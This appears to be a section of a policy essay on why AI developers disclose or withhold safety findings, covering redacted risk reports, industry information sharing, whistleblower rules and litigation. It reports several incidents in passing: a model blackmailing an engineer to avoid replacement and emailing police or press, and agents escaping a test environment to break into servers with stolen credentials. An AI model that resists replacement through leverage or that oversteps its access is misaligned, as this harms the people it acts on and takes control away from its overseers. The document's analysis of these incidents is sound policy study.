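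Reporting rules had not closed the gap. Sandhaus and colleagues note that companies share little beyond the legal minimum, which is often just facts such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Even the most comprehensive crash datasets omit the speed at impact. The driving data companies release mostly shows ordinary journeys, a serious omission because the cars' software is weakest in unusual situations. Sandhaus and colleagues cite earlier research in which vision systems trained on too few unusual situations scored as low as 12.8% on a standard measure of how many objects they detect.

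Self-driving cars were also Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a market that rewards safety. The interviews suggest that this reward can make companies more reluctant to share safety knowledge. If customers pay for a safer car, knowing how to build one becomes valuable, and a company has more reason to keep that knowledge from competitors. The market may well encourage each company to learn from its own crashes but discourage it from sharing the lessons.

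The study has considerable limits. Sandhaus and colleagues found the twelve interviewees through their own professional networks. That year's layoffs at Waymo and the closure of Argo AI may also have made people more protective. The interviewees described attitudes, and most probably did not make the final decision about what their company released. The study gives good evidence that the commercial motive exists, but it does not estimate how much data companies would share without it.

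Failures in frontier AI are easier to hide than car crashes, because nobody outside the company sees a safeguard fail inside a data center. They would also be easier to report, since a few paragraphs about a failed safeguard would take far less work to prepare than labeled sensor recordings. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared virtual platform of crash-prone road situations, where every company could test its cars without revealing how its own software handles them. The idea carries over fairly well to AI. Developers could share the situation in which a model misbehaved and keep the model's design and the fix to themselves. That would work for an agent that deleted files it should have left alone, but hardly for a model that gave useful advice on pathogens, because sharing the situation would itself be hazardous.

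### Reports with passages removed

A company can also let an outside reviewer read what it withholds from the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025. That year, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe (METR, 2025). Anthropic also answered follow-up questions, though METR could not publish all of the answers.

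In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions by the same four criteria as in 2025: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons held up, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them bore on a point where METR disagreed with the company. Anthropic had made five redactions, labeling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although part of one could have been published with little downside. The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions.

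Redactions cover only what a company wrote into the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which did not review whether each answer belonged in the public report. One answer led METR to drop a criticism, and another led it to soften one. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated what the model could do. METR mentioned this in its review, so other developers could still learn of the flaw. METR had no redactions to comment on in its May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but the report still relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

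Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens by saying that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

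Any company could also have left the project at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. This is a significant concession because readers cannot tell a company that withdrew from one that METR never approached.

Two reviews from the autumn make the May assurance look less typical. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of a report that Anthropic had issued in August. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though their best guess was still that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The public therefore learned that the missing examples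 were evidence of weaker monitoring, but not what the examples were.

In November, Anthropic removed much more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

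The difference from March is partly due to the subject. To show that a model is unlikely to sabotage anything, a company mostly has to describe how the model behaves, which tells rivals little about how to build one. But evidence that AI is speeding up research may also show which uses of AI work best, and that would help competitors. Redaction seems to work tolerably well where the evidence of danger and the trade secret are separate, but it works badly where they are the same, as they largely are for AI that automates AI research.

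One omission in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is harder to explain as protection of trade secrets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

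The public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate, but it omitted the company's uncertainty, which would have taught a competitor very little. The omission mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), while agreeing that catastrophic risk was low, found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This doesn't prove concealment, as someone may have cut the uncertainty simply to shorten a paragraph, but it is a clear case of partial disclosure that left readers more certain than the company was.

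### Good reasons and convenient ones

Companies have strong reasons for keeping some of this material secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The danger from attackers is more serious, because a developer that publishes a working method for getting past its safeguards cannot take it back. The same method may work on other companies' models, including openly released ones that nobody can repair once people have downloaded them.

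Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to align models with what people want. It made chatbots useful enough to sell, and the money paid for more capable models. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, could have a similar effect. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast therefore has a reason to want some of this work kept private, even if secrecy does nothing for the developer's profits.

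Publishing also takes time. A note good enough for colleagues may need weeks of extra experiments before outsiders can rely on it, which leaves less time for the next safety project. Reasons like this probably explain most unpublished safety research. A company that had to give away all its safety methods might also invest less in finding them, or stop labeling the work as safety research.

A single redaction can serve both a legitimate purpose and the developer's commercial interest. Keeping research methods from other developers may slow a dangerous race, and it certainly protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell which reason decided the matter, and the people who made the decision may not know either, so it is more useful to check whether the secrecy goes further than the stated reason requires.

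One way to test a developer's reason for secrecy is to ask whom it justifies excluding. Fear of attackers is a reason to keep a method from the public, and fear of competitors is a reason to keep it from competitors. Neither is much of a reason to keep it from a reviewer who has promised confidentiality and can keep it secure, so a developer that turned away every such reviewer would need a different reason. Anthropic accepts this distinction, since it offers evaluators deep access to address what it cannot publish, and in October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

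Outsiders can also judge a company's reason for secrecy by how long it withholds information. Commercial value fades, so a company that cites it should be able to name a publication date, as DeepMind's embargo does, and outsiders can check whether the paper then appears. Security may justify a longer delay, since instructions for making a pathogen, for example, may stay dangerous for decades. Another check is to compare how a company treats good and bad test results. If it publishes the score whenever a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities but cites security whenever one fails, security is a poor explanation for the secrecy, because a score alone helps an attacker very little. This comparison does not work for the prompts used in the test, because those that elicited dangerous capabilities are more dangerous to publish than those that failed.

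A reviewer who has read both versions can best apply these checks, but then outsiders have to trust the reviewer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relying on this trust is not enough. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies cannot get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She admits that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. METR withheld the prompts and code from one of its own investigations.

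### Sharing among rivals

Developers could share risk information privately with one another if their main worry is that attackers will read what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to arrange this. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first stage. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how the arrangement works.

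Members may share only information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to them, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These measures address much of the commercial objection, because a member can warn the others about a new way to bypass safeguards without publishing it where attackers could see it or revealing its own training methods.

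The limits on using shared information probably protect some secrets better than others. A company can promise not to copy a technique, but an engineer who hears that a rival's model has a surprising capability cannot forget that it is possible. Members may therefore share information about attacks by outsiders, which threaten all of them, more readily than discoveries about their own best models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability.

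It is hard to say how well the arrangement works. The Frontier Model Forum reported in May 2026 that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" in the first year. It gave no examples and no count of each member's contributions, so readers cannot tell which members shared a great deal and which only listened. Cotra is more pessimistic about private channels. Without naming the Forum, she writes that people have tried sharing evidence between laboratories and found it very difficult, and that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read rivals' papers and risk reports for practical guidance but seldom find enough detail.

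Sharing among the six companies is valuable because they build many of the most capable models. But even if they shared everything the agreement covers, Chinese developers, smaller companies and university researchers would learn nothing from the exchange unless a member chose to publish. The Forum plans to bring in more frontier companies and to explore sharing with governments. Cotra wants independent scientists involved because they gain much less than company staff from moving fast, but they would still depend on what the companies make public.

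## Reputation and what employees may say

Some evidence of danger would give rivals no commercially useful knowledge and would not help attackers, but a developer may still withhold it to protect its reputation. A developer that reports a frightening flaw in its own model attracts criticism, while a rival whose model has the same flaw attracts none as long as it publishes nothing.

The size of this penalty depends on how much people infer about other companies' models from one company's disclosure. Developers build frontier models in similar ways, so if one model has a flaw, the others are more likely to have it too. Suppose readers think two models each have a 20% chance of having some flaw, and then one developer confirms that its model has it. Careful readers might raise their estimate for the other model to 70%. If they leave it at 20%, the developer that ran the test seems five times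 as likely to have the flaw as a competitor that may never have tested for it.

### Blackmail and emails to the police

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing the company's tests of the model. In one test the model played an office assistant and read invented emails showing that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes locked users out of systems, or emailed the press and the police, when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to the right tools and an instruction to act boldly.

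Both findings led to headlines about Claude. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the second on social media. He then deleted the post as it spread without its context, and explained that the behavior did not occur in normal use. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behavior a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off.

A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a similar blackmail scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Independent programmers who imitated the other test found that some rival models contacted the authorities too. Rival developers had avoided the May headlines because nobody had yet published such results about their models.

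Some of the criticism was fair, though. A business that lets a model read its email has good reason to object if the model might report it to the police over a misunderstanding. Anthropic knew about the behavior when it put the model on sale, and publishing the flaw didn't excuse that. The blackmail finding drew the opposite complaint, also reasonable, that the researchers had contrived a scenario which left the model few other options. Anthropic said it had seen no such case in real use. But fair criticism of either behavior would have applied to every company whose model shared it, and Anthropic received more because it had looked for the behavior and reported it.

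Anthropic says its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that August. It might have grown faster with more favorable coverage, but how much faster is hard to say, and the difference may have been small. Anyone who argues that developers gain a great deal by hiding such findings has to explain this growth.

Detailed reports also give critics more to criticize. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analysis of OpenAI's biological-risk tests on its o1-preview model. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the tests but concluded that they could not show whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. Decentralized discovery depends on such corrections, but a company could avoid this kind of criticism by publishing nothing.

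### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases. Whether Google broke that promise is disputed because, according to Transformer, some people argue that it did not require a report on the day of release.

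Google said that the first release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no separate card because it was not a frontier model. Neither reason is very satisfying, since the public could use both models and the promise covered "significant" releases. But no public evidence shows that either company was hiding a bad result, and only internal records could settle the question of motive. Google said in its April report that the model had reached none of its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which it expects a risk of severe harm. If Google had been hiding bad results, the report would probably have looked different. Haste explains the delay at least as well, because companies set launch dates in response to competition, and the staff who write the report may still be running tests.

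During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests. Even innocent delays do some harm, because once delays are common, a company with a bad result can report late without arousing suspicion. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, which should make a late report more suspicious.

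### When candor pays

Developers sometimes disclose information that embarrasses them, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

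The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often badly. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. It later used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

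Anthropic also corrected its previous risk report. In February, with the gap still open, it had rated the risk from its models as very low. That assessment had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic now says the rating should have been low rather than very low. The February report left out the gap because Anthropic didn't know about it. But the gap closed in April, and Anthropic didn't report it publicly until August. During those roughly four months, another developer with the same faulty setting could have gone on without checking for it, unless Anthropic had warned it privately. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for similar gaps. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

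Press coverage was less damaging than one might expect. The Next Web put the filters in its headline, but most coverage led with another part of the report, Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misalignment. It probably helped that the gap had closed and that the search had found no clear misuse. A company can disclose a gap like that without much embarrassment, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of what a developer would do about a gap that was still open or that somebody had used.

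Anthropic's candor in the same document also had limits. Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model compare the draft with internal records, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still left the incident out.

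Fear of exposure can give a company reason to disclose its failures even if it cares little about its reputation. Suppose a developer loses some goodwill by announcing a failure, and three times as much if outsiders reveal it. Announcing then loses less goodwill on average whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for the delay in 2026 and conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

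A missing filter inside a contractor platform is much harder for outsiders to find than a hijacked website, whose owner may notice, so fear of exposure probably explains little of what Anthropic did in August. A company that sells itself as careful may gain from a record of admitting mistakes, and some of its staff may have thought that others needed to know. But outsiders cannot count on every developer having these motives.

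### Employees as a way out for bad news

Rules about what employees may say can change what a company chooses to publish, because employees raise the chance that a failure is exposed. Suppose 50 employees know about a failure, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the total falls to about 22%. If exposure would do three times as much harm to the company as an announcement, the company would do better to announce the failure at 64% and keep quiet at 22%. These figures are only illustrative, since real employees talk to one another and their decisions aren't independent.

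In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known of the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

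Unlike a confidentiality clause, the non-disparagement clause restricted opinions as well as evidence. A former employee who kept every trade secret could still break it by saying that the company was careless. Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders who heard no complaints had no way to know that former employees had been paid not to complain.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets. Their most contested request was that companies not retaliate against employees who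 go public with confidential risk information after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

Informal pressure can also keep research from the public. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, AI that could match people at most work. He also said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Kokotajlo had left on bad terms, so his account needs support from others, but it is consistent with the anonymous policy researcher's statement that OpenAI had made it harder to publish a problem without a solution.

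### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) that the three handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and that its investigation found a pattern of misconduct. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

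The timing made people suspicious because OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate too. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

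OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. It also gave no specifics. This may protect the employees' privacy or the secrets at issue, but it means outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account.

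Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. By their account, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed the access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking a story to The Information about a new OpenAI model that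 was harder to monitor.

More details came out later in the month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A company has reason to worry about such messages because it cannot find out afterwards what its staff disclosed. But many people use them out of habit, and the setting does not prove that anyone sent a secret. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

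Both sides could be describing the same conduct honestly. If an employee removes what he considers sensitive from a document and sends the rest to a safety group, he may think he has shared nothing confidential, while his employer may think the decision was never his to make. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of two safety researchers in 2024, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers.

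The public evidence from October does not prove that OpenAI dismissed anyone to conceal a danger, because nobody has shown what the three shared or that it included risk information the company wanted to hide. But even justified dismissals can deter other employees. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct considered normal a month earlier had apparently become grounds for dismissal, so everyone had to guess what was allowed. A cautious employee who has to guess will avoid even the contacts that the company allows. The evidence that colleagues were afraid is secondhand and comes from people with a grievance, but an unexplained dismissal would plausibly frighten them.

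It is especially hard for employees to know what they may say because the same organizations can be authorized partners at one time and outsiders at another. Nolan notes that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the Hugging Face breach. An employee who answered their questions then might well be unsure whether he could still do so a week later.

A letter from 20 House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, raises a more direct question about withholding. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention those warnings. If the account is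 right, the warnings reached executives who could act on them but went no further. Whether the omission was concealment depends on what Casar had asked and why OpenAI left the warnings out.

### A complaint about care

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, accused the company of lack of care rather than secrecy in an essay for The Atlantic. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he told NPR the culture at OpenAI "is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the passages of the essay that TechCrunch quoted. In them Robinson writes that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error,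 that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wants frontier companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

Robinson's complaint also counts against decentralized discovery, but for a different reason. He objects to learning from failures when the failures are becoming too large, which is close to the premise that some failures would be too big to serve as lessons. Even perfect candor would not answer that objection. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

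He led the writing of the safety reports, so he was better placed than almost anyone to know if managers had removed bad results from them, and he was willing to attack the company in public. In his essay he complained of haste, not concealment, which is weak evidence against systematic suppression in those reports. It is weak because he may still owe the company confidentiality. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had time to consider big changes, and people who work like that will leave a good deal unpublished without anyone telling them to.

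### Whom California's law protects

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its law matters most to their staff. After the dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, summarized the general legal position in comments that Nolan quotes. California protects whistleblowers from being fired for disclosing information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not for disclosing it to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside safety organization, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

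California's frontier AI law, SB 53, added protections in January 2026 for frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to risks on the scale of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

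Safety researchers like Korbak and Balesni probably held the kind of job the law covers. But METR and Redwood Research are not on its list of recipients, so the law would not protect anything the researchers told those groups. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring used the kind of channel the law protects, and their warning stayed inside the company.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. During Anthropic's filter failure, any of the roughly 50,000 people on its platforms might have noticed that the model answered questions it should have refused, but most worked for outside vendors, and the final law's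 special protections would not have covered them. An engineer outside the safety teams who came across an alarming log would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The requirement that a risk be catastrophic is another obstacle. An employee who learns of a near miss, or of a safeguard that failed without causing harm, may find it hard to argue that the public faces a specific and substantial danger. Yet other developers could learn from these cases without anyone first being harmed.

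Other developers may learn nothing even from a protected report. The report goes to an official who can investigate the company, and the attorney general's annual summary of such reports, due from 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated. For this reason, the signers of the 2024 letter wanted a right to go public as a last resort. There are also strong arguments against such a right. An employee can misjudge what would help an attacker or a foreign government, and nobody can undo the publication. A company that cannot trust its staff with secrets may also tell fewer of them what its tests found, which would leave fewer people able to warn anyone.

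Employers could avoid much of this difficulty by stating more clearly what they permit. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. With a written list of approved recipients and subjects, a company could punish real leaks without leaving its staff to guess which conversations could get them fired.

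## Legal liability and the incentive not to test

A developer has a reason to hide a bad test result if it fears its rivals or the press, but if it fears lawsuits it may prefer not to run the test at all, because a court can make it hand over whatever its staff wrote down.

Many lawsuits over dangerous products allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, which is much easier if the company's own testers described the danger in a report. Each side must give the other its relevant documents before trial, so plaintiffs can often obtain such reports. Learning of a danger can also create a duty to warn customers or tell a regulator, which the company could not have broken if it had not known.

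### OpenAI's internal records in court

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are now suing the company in California.

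The plaintiffs' most important allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The plaintiffs have not yet proved this. OpenAI says it learned only after the attack that the shooter had opened a second account, and Sam Altman has apologized for the failure to alert the police.

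If the allegation is true, the recommendation shows that people inside the company had recognized the danger. A company that never reviewed its users' conversations would have had no recommendation for plaintiffs to quote. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that no court has applied this duty to warn to an AI company, so its effect depends largely on how judges define it. A company can reduce its exposure by reviewing fewer conversations if the duty covers only threats that staff noticed, but not if it also covers threats that a careful company would have noticed.

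In September, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On December 3, a U.S. federal judge ordered the company to make most of them public (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). She allowed the parties to propose sealing the conversations about weapons and explosives, which are an obvious information hazard.

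California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, draws on a wider range of records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could act destructively and deceptively, and that it broke its own internal policies when testing them. A company with no written safety policy could not be accused of breaking one. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state put that admission in the opening pages of its complaint, so the investigation made public a fact that other developers can use, somewhat to OpenAI's disadvantage.

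Public candor can also expose a developer to legal risk. Eight other states sued OpenAI on October 14, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that they cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. The states also rely on whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the opening paragraph lists reported incidents.

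Hiding records after a lawsuit begins carries its own legal risk. News organizations suing OpenAI over copyright have asked a judge to punish it for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that evidence in the copyright litigation also includes private warnings from OpenAI and Microsoft employees that their products could replace journalism. A lawyer who has watched these cases might well advise a client to write less down or to avoid looking for bad news.

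### Why forced disclosure can reduce testing

A company can have a reason not to test even if nobody can sue it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model many firms, each selling a different product. No firm knows at first how much harm its product will do, but each can pay for a test to find out, and testing costs some firms more than others. A firm that tests can prove its result to buyers. Buyers know how common each level of harm is, but they cannot see whether a firm has tested.

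Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. Buyers therefore conclude that a silent firm has not tested, and they expect average harm from its product. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad results can stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from an untested firm, as in Dye's account of managers who may have nothing to report. Buyers therefore expect more than average harm from a silent firm, and firms publish only results that show less harm than buyers expect from silent firms.

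Testing is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, because the firm can keep quiet about a bad result and avoid the suspicion that falls on firms that never tested. Mandatory disclosure removes both advantages.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The product does harm of either 0 or 0.4 to each buyer, with equal probability. If buyers expect harm h, the number who buy at price p is 1 − p − h. The firm maximizes its profit by charging (1 − h)/2, which earns it (1 − h)²/4.

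| Harm that buyers expect | Best price | Profit before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (proven safe) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (average) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 (proven dangerous) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 0.25 half the time and 0.09 the other half, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for a firm that does not test. The test is worth only 0.01 to the firm because a bad result lowers its earnings nearly as much as a good result raises them.

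Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result stays silent and earns the same as a firm that never tested. The value of the test is therefore half the gap between 0.25 and what a silent firm earns. If buyers assume that hardly anyone tests, they expect average harm from a silent firm, so it earns 0.16 and the test is worth 0.045. If they assume that everyone tests, a silent firm earns 0.09 and the test is worth 0.08. A test costing 0.03 is worth running under voluntary disclosure, whatever buyers assume, but not under mandatory disclosure.

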